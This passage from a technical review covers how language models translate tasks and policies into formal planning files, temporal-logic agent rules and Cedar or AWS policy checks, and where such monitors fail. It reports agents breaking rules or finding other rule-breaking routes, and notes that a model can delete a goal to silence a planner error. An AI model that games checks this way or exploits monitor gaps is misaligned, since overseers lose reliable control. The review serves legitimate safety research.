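| 2. Take | at fridge, holding sample | in hand | open |
| 3. Go | at bench, holding sample | in hand | open |
| 4. Put down | at bench, hand empty | on bench | open |

VAL goes through the same states. It accepts the plan because the preconditions hold at every step and the sample ends up on the bench. But the plan leaves the fridge open, so everything still in it gets warm. Both programs worked correctly. Shutting the fridge would add a step that the goal doesn't require, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan leaves it out. If the goal had included `(fridge-shut)`, VAL would have rejected this plan and the planner would have added the missing step.

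This error leaves out a condition and so makes the plan shorter, much as a missing condition made the weak theorem about groups with 312 elements easier to prove.

Even the complete goal concerns only the final state. If the robot could walk back from the bench, the goal would allow a plan that leaves the fridge open during the trip and shuts it afterwards. Preventing this requires a rule that constrains every action, like the safety rules for agents in the next section.

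*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar omission in a real test. The task was to have a rover collect a soil sample, send the results to a lander and recharge as few times as possible. The model's problem file had the right goal but no instruction to minimize recharging. The planner found a plan, and VAL accepted it. A language model meant to compare the file with the English description also accepted the file.

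### How often the descriptions are right

To measure such errors, a program has to check whether two problem files describe the same task. Comparing the text doesn't work, because one file may state a fact that another leaves implicit. For example, a goal that specifies what is underneath every block also determines which blocks have nothing on top.

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, solved this for three simple domains. Their program adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is met. It then represents each file as a graph of objects and facts, and checks whether the objects can be matched so that the two graphs are identical. Zuo and colleagues proved that the program reports a match exactly when the two problems are equivalent by their definition. Equivalence tests for Lean statements, such as BEq, have no such guarantee and leave many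 pairs undecided. Planetarium still needs a trusted reference file, and people had to work out by hand which implicit facts to add in each domain.

Of the problem files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1 per cent had valid syntax and 94.4 per cent were solvable, but only 24.8 per cent were correct. The best result, 34.2 per cent, came from a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, after training on the benchmark's own examples. Many of the errors came from declaring types for objects in domains that don't use types, rather than from misunderstanding the task. Scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this fault.

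These figures are out of date, although *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety checks on agents' plans, still cites them as evidence that writing specifications is the bottleneck. Rosa and colleagues ran newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems each. On the first attempt, without a worked example, GPT-5.5 wrote an equivalent file for 93 per cent of the problems and Claude Opus 4.7 for 97 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini, a small older model, did so for 18 per cent.

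Planetarium's descriptions come from templates and stay close to the PDDL, so they are easier to translate than ordinary requests. Rosa and colleagues also tried problems involving time and quantities such as fuel. On these problems, 93 to 100 per cent of the two stronger models' files passed all the automatic checks, but only 7 to 25 per cent matched the reference. Since a file can differ from the reference and still describe the task correctly, the share of correct files is unknown.

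### PDDLCoder

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, August 2026) tested a harder version of the task, in which the model writes both files. The English description lists the objects, the starting situation, the goal and the names of the actions, but the model has to work out most preconditions and effects.

PDDLCoder is an agent that edits its files repeatedly. It can check their syntax, run Fast Downward, and ask another language model to criticize the resulting plan. Laule and colleagues compared it with two earlier translation systems, NL2Plan and VML_PDDL, and with two methods that ask for a plan directly. One of these, ISR-LLM, has the model review its plan, while the other only has it reason step by step. All five used the model DeepSeek v4 Flash on 106 problems from four domains that the researchers had held out for testing:

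| Method | What the model produces | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | both files, revised as needed | 95 (89.6%) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | a plan | 79 (74.5%) |
| ISR-LLM | a plan, revised after review | 74 (69.8%) |
| NL2Plan | both files, in a fixed order of stages | 48 (45.3%) |
| VML_PDDL | both files, chosen from several drafts | 37 (34.9%) |

Both direct methods beat both earlier translation systems, so translating a problem into a formal language does not by itself make plans more reliable. Translation helped most on large problems. Step-by-step reasoning solved no problem with more than 100 objects, but PDDLCoder solved the largest problem in the test. Each method ran only once on each problem, so small differences may be due to chance.

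A planner can find a plan that doesn't solve the task. This happened in nine of PDDLCoder's 11 failures, and in the other two the planner found no plan. Weaker models produced plans that failed more often. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, solved 65 problems and produced plans that failed for another 31.

### What an applicable plan has passed

The 89.6 per cent is the share of problems for which PDDLCoder produced an "applicable" plan. A plan counts as applicable only if every action works when a simulator carries it out and the simulator's own goal holds at the end. PDDLCoder had no access to the simulator while writing the files. The test would therefore catch the open fridge if the simulator's goal included a shut fridge.

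Passing the test does not show that the files are correct, and Laule and colleagues do not claim it does. The test covers one plan for one problem, so a domain file may contain a wrong rule that this plan never uses but a later one will. An incomplete goal can also pass by luck. If a spring closed the fridge door, the four-step plan would leave it shut, and the missing goal would go unnoticed until the robot used a fridge without a spring.

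A language model also converts each plan into the simulator's format, which can introduce errors. When Laule and colleagues tested this step on plans from correct files, 98.1 per cent of the converted plans worked. The conversion could therefore have caused one or two of PDDLCoder's failures.

More importantly, the simulators run on PDDL files that people wrote or collected for the benchmark, so the test in effect compares the model's description with a trusted one. Someone who needs a model to describe a new laboratory usually has no trusted description. *SPAR* (2025), which has models write planning domains for drones, notes that methods using automatic feedback often assume access to the true environment. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly point out that if a simulator replaces the checker, someone still has to write the simulator.

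### What trying the plan can expose

Three errors in the files for the fridge task would have very different consequences:

| Error in the files | Planner | VAL, with the same files | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The initial state omits "hand empty" | finds no plan | has nothing to check | does not start |
| "Take" does not require an open fridge | finds a three-step plan | accepts it | hits the fridge door |
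| The goal omits "fridge shut" | finds a four-step plan | accepts it | completes every step and leaves the fridge open |

An error like the one in the "take" action is easier to notice in planning than in mathematics. The planner has the robot take the sample through a closed door, and VAL accepts the plan because it checks it against the same wrong rule. But as soon as the robot or a realistic simulator tries the first step, anyone can see that the description is wrong, even without reading PDDL. A Lean definition that omits a condition can't be tested by physically carrying it out. The closest equivalent is the DLMF project's numerical check.

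If the problem file leaves out a goal, such as shutting the fridge, running the plan will not expose the omission, because every action works as described. Someone has to know that the fridge should be shut, or the simulator has to test for it. If the same model writes both the problem file and the simulator's test of success, it can leave the goal out of both.

Real trials can also do damage. A robot that hits a fridge door may need a new gripper, and some actions, such as throwing away a sample, can't be undone. A simulator avoids this damage but can model the world inaccurately. This problem is much larger in proposals to check advanced AI against a model of the world.

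### Why planner feedback misses wrong goals

Several systems from 2026 send a planner's error messages back to the language model so that it can repair its files. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery problem in which the model left out the fact that a road connects two places. The truck can't move, so the planner finds no plan. The planner's report helps locate the missing fact, and the model adds the road. The loop stops when the planner succeeds or the system runs out of attempts.

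*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) uses feedback from several planners, including reports that a planner failed to find a plan because the goal was unreachable, the search took too long or the search ran out of memory.

Omitting a fact from the goal can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. For example, a plan that achieves both "sample on bench" and "fridge shut" also achieves "sample on bench" alone. Omitting a precondition can't make it unsolvable either, because a plan that met all the preconditions still meets the ones that are left. The planner will therefore never report either omission, however many rounds of feedback the model gets.

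However, removing a goal can make an unsolvable problem solvable. If the model forgot to give the robot a "shut" action, no plan could meet the full goal. The right repair is to add the action, but deleting "fridge shut" from the goal would also get rid of the error message. In the same way, Lean's error messages led to many of the unfaithful translations that Zhang and colleagues found. In the delivery example, if the missing road is really closed, adding it to the file would produce a valid plan that the truck can't carry out.

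Jiang and colleagues first trained four small models to write problem files and then added planner feedback. The feedback added 0.6 to 7.9 percentage points to the share of well-formed files that the planner could solve. The overlap between the facts in the models' files and those in the reference files changed much less, by −0.4 to +2.3 points.

Repair can also move a file further from its reference. In one test by Rosa and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini revised its files for 60 problems about depots, deliveries and satellites in response to automatic checks and a model's criticism. The share of files that passed all the checks rose from 40 to 42 per cent, but the share that matched the reference fell from 67 to 57 per cent. With GPT-5.5, both shares rose slightly.

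### Feedback about meaning

Better feedback has to come from something other than the model's own files. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026) use plans that are known to work. VAL runs each plan with the domain file that the model wrote, and if the plan fails, the model is told which action was blocked or that the goal was not reached. This exposes rules that are too strict, but not missing preconditions, because a plan that works with a precondition also works without it.

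Oswald and colleagues therefore score a finished domain by testing plans in both directions. They average the share of correct plans that work in the model's domain and the share of plans from the model's domain that work in the correct one. If the robot's "take" action lacks its precondition, every correct plan still works in the faulty domain, so the first share is 1. If all the plans from the faulty domain reach through the closed door, none of them works in the correct domain, so the second share is 0 and the score is ½. The low second share shows that the rules are too loose. This test requires the correct domain file, so it is useful for research but not for a new task.

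Oswald and colleagues also give the model feedback based on landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every correct plan. "The fridge is open" is a landmark for moving the sample. If the fridge is never open during a plan, the plan must come from a faulty description, even if VAL accepts it.

PDDLCoder's critic is a language model that reads the English description and the plan but not the PDDL files, so the files can't influence its reading of the task. It doesn't need known plans or landmarks. When Laule and colleagues removed it, the system solved 73 problems instead of 95, and 28 plans failed in the simulator instead of 9. The critic helped most in a new domain about moving rings between pegs, where the success rate was 40 per cent without it and 93 per cent with it. The agent's first plans there often pulled a ring out from under another, which the English description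 never explicitly forbids. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, however, the success rate was 85 per cent without the critic and 75 per cent with it.

The system thus relies on another language model to catch errors of meaning, and that model has the same weaknesses as such judges have in mathematics. When Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts by GPT-4.1-mini by hand, they agreed with only 13. The model had accepted 12 files, 3 of them unfaithful, and rejected 12, 8 of them faithful. A stronger model would probably do better, but they did not audit one.

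### What is left for people to read

Planning can still make oversight considerably easier, because plans can be very long and goals are often short. The plans in PDDLCoder's test had up to 557 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 steps in the experiment by Corrêa and colleagues. If the action rules are right, nobody has to read those steps to know that they reach the stated goal. An expert can review the rules once for all the tasks in a laboratory, which leaves one goal to check for each task.

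An omission is hard to notice in a file, though. A program could make it easier to spot by listing every difference between the first and last states of the plan. For the robot, the list would show that the sample and the robot have moved to the bench and that the fridge has changed from shut to open. Someone who knows nothing about PDDL would see the problem at once. The list can include only facts that the domain file mentions, so if the model never described the fridge door, a person would still have to think of it.

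## Formal safety rules for agents that use tools

A PDDL goal concerns only the final state, so it can't stop a robot from leaving the fridge open during its trip. Many safety rules concern what happens along the way, especially the order of actions. These rules matter most for tool-using agents, which are language models that act by calling programs, such as those that look up an order, book a flight or send a payment. The sequence of calls and their results is the agent's trace. A safety rule can be written as a formula that each trace either satisfies or violates.

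### A rule about the order of actions

The standard language for such rules is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. Three of them are enough for most rules about agents:

- G p ("globally") means that p holds at every step from now on.
- F p ("eventually") means that p holds now or at some later step.
- p W q ("weak until") means that p holds at every step before the first one where q holds. If q never holds, p must hold throughout.

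The rule "no access to records before login" becomes (not access) W login. One of these two traces complies with it:

| Step | Compliant trace | Violating trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search the help pages | search the help pages |
| 2 | log in | open a record |
| 3 | open a record | log in |

In the compliant trace, the agent first logs in at step 2 and opens no record before then. In the violating trace, the agent opens a record at step 2 and first logs in at step 3. The formula is false from step 2 onward, even after the agent logs in. An agent that searches the help pages and then stops also complies, because it never opens a record.

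This formula is weaker than most companies would want, because a customer could log in and then read someone else's records. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give a stricter example for an online shop. The agent may open an order only if it has successfully looked up the customer by email and that customer owns the order. Even this version doesn't quite match the shop's policy, which also lets customers identify themselves by name and postcode.

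Rules can also impose duties, such as F booked, which requires the agent to make a booking at some point. An agent breaks a prohibition at a particular step, but it breaks a duty only if the trace ends with the duty unfulfilled. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) therefore checks prohibitions before each call and duties once the trace is complete.

### Checking a plan in advance or each action as it happens

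If a complete plan exists, a program can test it against the formula before the agent does anything irreversible. This works well for fixed workflows. Dantas and colleagues describe a tool, AgentProof, that checks workflow diagrams with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. It found that 55 per cent of 18 workflows failed a rule about human approval.

Most agents, however, choose each action only after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to test. Instead, a monitor has to check each proposed call against the trace so far and block any that would make the formula false.

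A monitor that allows only calls that keep the trace compliant can enforce prohibitions over a run of any length. The empty trace complies, so the trace still complies after every step. The guarantee assumes that the monitor sees every action and that the trace is accurate. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found that recorded runs in existing benchmarks rarely include approvals and never include times, so rules about an agent's history can only be checked by flagging risky types of action.

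Blocking forbidden tool calls doesn't ensure that an agent fulfils its duties. Suppose a company allows one ticket per trip and requires that the ticket held at the end of booking be refundable. If the agent can't exchange tickets and buys a non-refundable one, it breaks no prohibition at that moment, but it can no longer meet the requirement.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) looks ahead for such dead ends. The system translates a company manual into LTL and turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses results. A program analyzes the game, and a monitor uses the results to block calls that leave no compliant way to finish and recommend calls that bring the agent closer to fulfilling a duty. The monitor also blocks the agent from declaring the task done while a duty is open. Z3 handles restrictions on details such as ticket class,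 because LTL alone can't express conditions on numbers or text.

### Rules that people write

The most direct way to get a formal rule is to write it by hand. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for this purpose. One of their rules concerns an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
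end
```

The rule applies whenever the agent is about to make a transfer. If the recipient is not a family member (the exclamation mark means "not"), the system asks the user to confirm. Other rules can stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider. This rule is easy to read, but much of its meaning depends on `is_to_family_member`, ordinary code that someone has to write correctly.

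Hand-written rules stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any of the hazardous instructions in ten categories. Without the rules, it had carried out up to 78.57 per cent of the instructions in a category. Its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. The rules were based on detailed descriptions of the risks, so the result shows how well they work against dangers known in advance.

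Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had OpenAI's model o1 write rules. In the household tests, 95.56 per cent of the cases these rules flagged were risky, but the rules caught only 70.96 per cent of the risky cases. In driving simulations, the rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. Current models are much stronger than o1, but a missing rule is still harder to notice than one that is too strict, because it doesn't interrupt anyone.

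### Rules that a model translates

Companies already have many rules in ordinary language. Some systems translate these into Cedar, an open language from Amazon Web Services for specifying who may do what. A Cedar policy consists of "permit" and "forbid" rules, and it allows a request only if some "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. A solver can compare two policies on every possible request, which testing can't do.

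*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a musician who shares an unreleased album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. AutoCedar first has a model translate each sentence into a short condition, which a person or another model approves. A program then uses the approved conditions to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. After that, a model writes the policy, and the solver checks it against both sets. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy, the solver found a counterexample in which the producer downloads an embargoed track.

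The solver can't detect a mistake in the approved conditions. If the model represents "band member" as a job title, members of any band can download the album. Every later check uses the same vocabulary, so a reviewer has to notice the mistake at the start. But the reviewer reads short pieces, each next to its source sentence, instead of a long policy whose rules interact.

AutoCedar did considerably better than the same model, GPT-6-Luna, writing policies directly:

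| Test | AutoCedar | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to the reference, out of 200 | 178 | 132 |
| Requests from real requirements that the system could express, out of 316 | 270 | 253 |
| Correct decisions on those requests | 268 of 270 | 109 of 253 |

In the first test, AutoCedar finished 197 policies, and all of them passed its solver's checks. Nineteen of them, nearly 10 per cent, were still wrong. In 17 of the 19, the calculated requirements made the policy allow requests that the reference denies, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The 200 descriptions were also more explicit than real company documents, because a model had written them from structured specifications. The study didn't measure how well people would do as reviewers.

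In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and written policies into the policy language Cedar. A program rejects bad syntax, contradictions and vacuous rules, and a language model judges whether the meaning is right. They tested this on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. The automatic translation covered more of the rules than the 23 an earlier team had coded by hand.

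Mondl and colleagues measured how often the policy blocked recorded runs, but not how often its rules were correct. On ordinary tasks, it blocked 94 to 100 per cent of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. A single rule forbidding all changes would have scored 100 per cent, so the test can't distinguish an accurate policy from a useless one. Cedar also keeps no memory of earlier requests, so it can enforce "login before access" only if another program reports whether the user has logged in.

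Two other systems are designed to expose translation errors. In MENTOR, a second model writes example traces and labels each as compliant or not, and a program compares these labels with the formulas' results. Anand and colleagues describe agreement as evidence, not proof, that the translation is right. *VIGIL*, a system for checking agents' skills, instructs the translating model to answer "Unsupported" if it can't connect a rule to actions in the trace, according to its 2026 paper. Someone can then handle the rule by hand instead of relying on a guessed translation.

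### A review of 38 studies

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, checking and enforcing rules for agents. They found that models usually write grammatical formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), but no study reported a semantic error rate below 10 per cent for open-ended tasks. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules, and cite a household agent whose unsafe behaviour fell by 65.37 per cent.

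That figure comes from Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, who tested an agent based on GPT-4o mini in simulated homes. Their monitor doesn't prove that an action is safe. It learns from 30 recorded runs per task how often one situation leads to another, and uses these frequencies to estimate the chance that the rest of the run will stay safe. If the chance falls below a threshold, the monitor either warns the agent to reconsider or stops it:

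| Monitor, with a threshold of 90 per cent | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warns the agent | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stops the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

With warnings, the agent completed fewer than half of the tasks. The 80.4 per cent that the review gives as the completion rate is the share of the original rate that the agent kept.

The review's best-known finding concerns the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly and without breaking a rule. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, in 2,970 runs with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The verifier that checked each action was the same language model with the company's rules in its instructions, so the experiment didn't test a logic engine.

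In the shop tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1 per cent of the rule-breaking actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed. Yet the safe success rate stayed below 5 per cent in most settings:

| Model and tasks | Completed / completed safely, no verifier | Completed / completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
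| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Agents often completed tasks in other ways that also broke the rules. In nearly 85 per cent of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and repeated itself or stalled. Checking roughly doubled or tripled the amount of text the models processed, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

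The safe success rate was close to zero before Sah and colleagues added the verifier, and blocking bad actions did little to raise it. Dantas and colleagues list this study as evidence that enforcement reduces the rate, but the table doesn't support that, because the rate never fell when the verifier was added.

The review rates the certainty of seven of its nine main claims as "Very Low", including those about the verifier tax and ProbGuard's early warnings. On its scale, this means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The two claims rated "Moderate" are that no agent scored above 60 per cent on a large safety benchmark and that models write grammatical LTL more than 90 per cent of the time.

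Even these ratings are generous, because Dantas and colleagues start each claim at "High" and mark it down, whereas the standard method starts observational studies at "Low". Their selection of studies also has gaps. When they repeated the search in September 2026, they found only 13 of their original 38 studies, along with ten older ones that they judged eligible but had missed.

### Why safe actions don't add up to a finished task

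A monitor that blocks every action prevents every forbidden one, but the agent completes no tasks. ProbGuard's stopping mode comes close to this extreme, with 2.60 per cent unsafe behaviour and 10.42 per cent of tasks completed. A guarantee that an agent takes no forbidden action therefore sets no minimum for the safe success rate.

Actions that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. *ProbGuard* gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and later goes to the front door for a package. A rule about single actions would have to allow both, since robots need to cook and to leave the kitchen. The danger is leaving the stove on unattended for too long, so the rule has to cover whether the stove is on, where the robot is and how long the stove has been unattended.

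If a monitor catches most violations but not all, its misses accumulate over a long task. Suppose it has a 94 per cent chance of catching each violation, independently of the others, and an agent attempts ten forbidden actions in one task. The chance of catching all ten is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54 per cent. A logic engine with a correct formula and an accurate trace avoids this problem because it catches every violation of that formula.

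Some systems help the agent continue after they block an action. Kamath and colleagues use an SMT solver to check each call against the trace, and have the model generate a different call if the first breaks a rule. They tested this on τ-bench with much stronger models than Sah and colleagues used. Compliance rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. Compliance was measured against the formulas, so a score of 100 per cent doesn't rule out errors like the missing name-and-postcode option.

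How a monitor responds also matters for weaker models. Elkoussy and Perez found that blocking a call with a warning improved compliance for five of seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations gave the worst results for four of the seven, because the agent had no chance to recover.

Newer models still leave many tasks unfinished or finish them improperly. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scores agents with a program that counts a case as successful only if the agent meets every required condition, including establishing the necessary facts before it acts. The best of ten combinations of model and software, Claude-5 in Claude Code, succeeded in 67.2 per cent of cases.

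## Amazon's checks of chatbot answers against written policies

Companies can use formal rules to check what a chatbot tells people, as well as to limit what an agent does. An airline, for example, wants its chatbot's answers about refunds for cancelled flights to match its written policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. It is part of Guardrails, a set of safety controls in Bedrock, the AWS product through which companies use language models.

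AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a company's rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and reports a "soundness" above 99 per cent. A later version, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives detailed test results. All but one of its authors list AWS as an affiliation, so the company that sells the service also tested it.

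### From a policy document to a verdict

The company first uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. A program splits it into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. One variable might be `tenureMonths`, the number of complete months someone has worked at the company. Each variable has a description in English, which helps models match it to a customer's words.

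People then review the rules. Experts can read them in logic, and everyone else can read an "if … then" version. Fixed templates produce this version, so no model can misdescribe a rule at this stage. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a "fidelity report" links each rule to the sentences it came from. Reviewers can write test questions with expected verdicts, or judge whether example cases generated by the solver should be possible. A long document still takes a lot of reading. When An and colleagues processed a 274-page document, they got 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

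Once the policy is in use, three language models separately translate each question and answer into premises (the facts the customer gave) and claims (what the chatbot concluded). If the translations agree, an SMT solver tests the claims against the rules. The company receives a verdict with the rules that support or contradict the answer, or with example cases if the rules don't settle it. The check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the service doesn't block anything. The company's own software has to decide whether to send the answer, have the chatbot rewrite it or ask the customer for more information.

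A verdict of "Valid" covers only what the models could translate. AWS gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service may still judge the claim valid. The service lists the parts it could not translate, so the company's software has to check that list as well as the verdict.

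### Three answers about parental leave

Suppose that full-time employees with at least 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave, and full-time employees with less are not. In the notation that the service uses, `=>` means "if … then" and comes before both parts of the rule:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (>= tenureMonths 12)) eligible)
(=> (and isFullTime (< tenureMonths 12)) (not eligible))
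```

The solver tests each answer twice, once together with the rules and the customer's facts, and once with the answer negated. Here the chatbot tells three employees that they are eligible:

| Employee's facts | Can "eligible" be true? | Can "not eligible" be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Yes | No | Valid |
| Full-time, 9 months | No | Yes | Invalid |
| 18 months, hours not stated | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |

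For the full-time employee with 18 months, the first rule applies because 18 is at least 12, so "not eligible" contradicts it and the answer follows. For the employee with 9 months, the second rule applies and contradicts the answer. The employee who didn't mention working hours could be full-time, and so eligible, or part-time, which the rules don't cover. The solver returns one case of each kind, and the chatbot can then ask about hours. If neither answer can be true, the verdict is "Impossible", meaning the facts or the rules contradict each other.

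The example cases can also reveal a possibility that people and models overlook. An and colleagues describe a park with discounts for older visitors and credits that cost 60 cents for each dollar of admission. A visitor aged over 65 has $35.40 to spend in the low season. A chatbot answers that this isn't enough because the normal price is $35.75, and two Claude models from 2025 gave the same answer. But the solver found that buying 15 credits lowers the price to about $35.34, even though using credits reduces the discount. Its verdict was only "Satisfiable", because the policy leaves open whether the visitor buys credits. The chatbot's answer is wrong for someone who is free to buy them.

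### When "at least" becomes "more than"

Now suppose that the model translates "at least 12 months" as "more than 12 months". The first rule then requires `(> tenureMonths 12)`, and the second denies leave to full-time employees with 12 months or less. Nothing changes for the employees with 9 and 18 months, so tests on them will pass. For a full-time employee with exactly 12 complete months, every verdict is reversed:

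| Chatbot's answer | Correct rules | Mistranslated rules |
|---|---|---|
| "You are eligible" | Valid | Invalid |
| "You are not eligible" | Invalid | Valid |

The service would approve a false answer and cite a rule as proof. The variable counts complete months, so the error affects each employee for a whole month, until they complete their thirteenth. Translating the chatbot's answer three times doesn't catch the error, because all three models can correctly write `tenureMonths = 12` and the mistake is in the policy. If the policy had only the first rule, the damage would be smaller, because the service would label both answers "Satisfiable" and approve neither.

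AWS's documentation twice encodes "12+ months" as more than 12 months, which wrongly excludes an employee with exactly 12. *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* uses a parental-leave rule with "at least 12 months" as its model of clear writing. But in *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*, a comment about employees with "12+ months" appears above a rule with `(> tenureMonths 12)`. *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* makes the same mistake when it repairs a policy for a "12+ months" requirement. These are examples for users and not evidence that the product makes this mistake, but they show how easily people who write about formal rules professionally can miss it. A reviewer could catch it by testing an employee with exactly 12 months.

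### What 99 per cent soundness means

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 pairs of questions and answers about written policies, running each pair three times. The answer was correct in 377 pairs. Most of the other 186 were correct answers that the researchers had altered, for example by reversing the claim or removing a necessary condition. Real chatbots may make different errors, and outsiders can't repeat the test because this version of the data isn't public.

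Nobody had reviewed the policies in this test. The last column of the table is calculated from the counts:

| Method | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Faulty answers approved, of 558 | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 191 (16.9%) | 14 | 6.8% |
| Three translations, all must agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 5.6% |
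| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, no solver | 622 (55.0%) | 49 | 7.3% |

In logic, a sound system proves only what follows from its assumptions. An and colleagues instead use "soundness" to mean the share of *all* decisions that are not false approvals. With ten false approvals in 1,689 decisions, the soundness is 99.4 per cent. A service that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. They acknowledge that the measure rewards caution, and explain that their customers want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. But someone who sees the verdict "Valid" needs to know how often that verdict is wrong, which in this test was about 1 time in 18.

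Requiring all three translations to agree cut false approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. This default setting approved only 15 per cent of correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning and no logic engine, approved nearly four times as many, and its approvals were only slightly less reliable. The solver's advantage in this test is smaller than "99 per cent soundness" suggests, although the service also gives reasons that people can check.

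Human review of the rules improved the results in a small test on an airline's refund policy. Before the review, the service approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 faulty ones. After several hours of work on the rules, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the faulty ones. The reviewers had run some of the test questions while they worked, and only about a third were new. They found that one rule denied refunds to passengers who don't take a flight that operated, while a later part of the document makes an exception for passengers denied boarding. The verdict "Impossible" exposed this conflict. Other problems needed a decision from the airline, such as whether passengers who fly after a five-hour delay can still get a refund.

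The default setting approved only 179 of the 1,689 answers in the main test, so a company that sends only approved answers would still have to handle the rest. One option is to give the solver's reasons to a language model and have it revise the answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent. But the same service checks every revision, so each round is another chance for a faulty answer to pass. In a test with 14 questions that the documents could not answer, the service approved one answer after up to ten revisions, compared with nine approved by a panel of language models.

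### Agreement on a wrong reading

The service gives each translated claim a confidence score, which is the share of the three translations that imply the claim. The solver compares meaning rather than wording, so "tenure is at least 12" and "tenure is not below 12" count as the same. By default, a claim gets the verdict "TranslationAmbiguous" unless all three translations imply it. The company can lower the threshold to get more definite verdicts, but AWS recommends this only as a last resort.

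As with proof checkers and model judges, agreement helps much less when the translations share their mistakes. Checks with a single translation approved 4.8 per cent of the faulty answers. If unrelated translation errors had caused all of these approvals, three translations would have agreed on about 0.01 per cent, or less than one answer in the test, but they agreed on ten. Most of the ten probably had a cause common to all three translations, such as a wrong rule in the policy, a sentence that every model misread, or a wrong label in the test data.

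A poor description of a variable can also cause the same error in all the models. AWS describes a translation in which "2 years" becomes `tenureMonths = 2` instead of 24, because the description doesn't mention converting years to months. If all three models made this mistake, the confidence score would be 1.0. The solver would then accept the false answer that a full-time employee with two years of service is not eligible for leave.

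Better descriptions reduce such errors. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced one tool that automatically rewrites descriptions to make ambiguous translations rarer, and another that changes a policy until it passes the company's tests. Either tool could hide an error instead of removing it. A new description might lead all the models to the same wrong translation, and a policy with the "more than 12 months" mistake passes every test that doesn't involve exactly 12 months.

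### Translating a rule back and forth

An and colleagues describe translating answers repeatedly, but not the policy itself, where a single wrong rule can affect thousands of answers. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* tests a solver-checked form of back-translation on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. If the formula made from the back-translated English isn't equivalent to the original formula, a model looks for the first step that changed the meaning, repairs it and repeats the steps after it. The system tries this up to three times.

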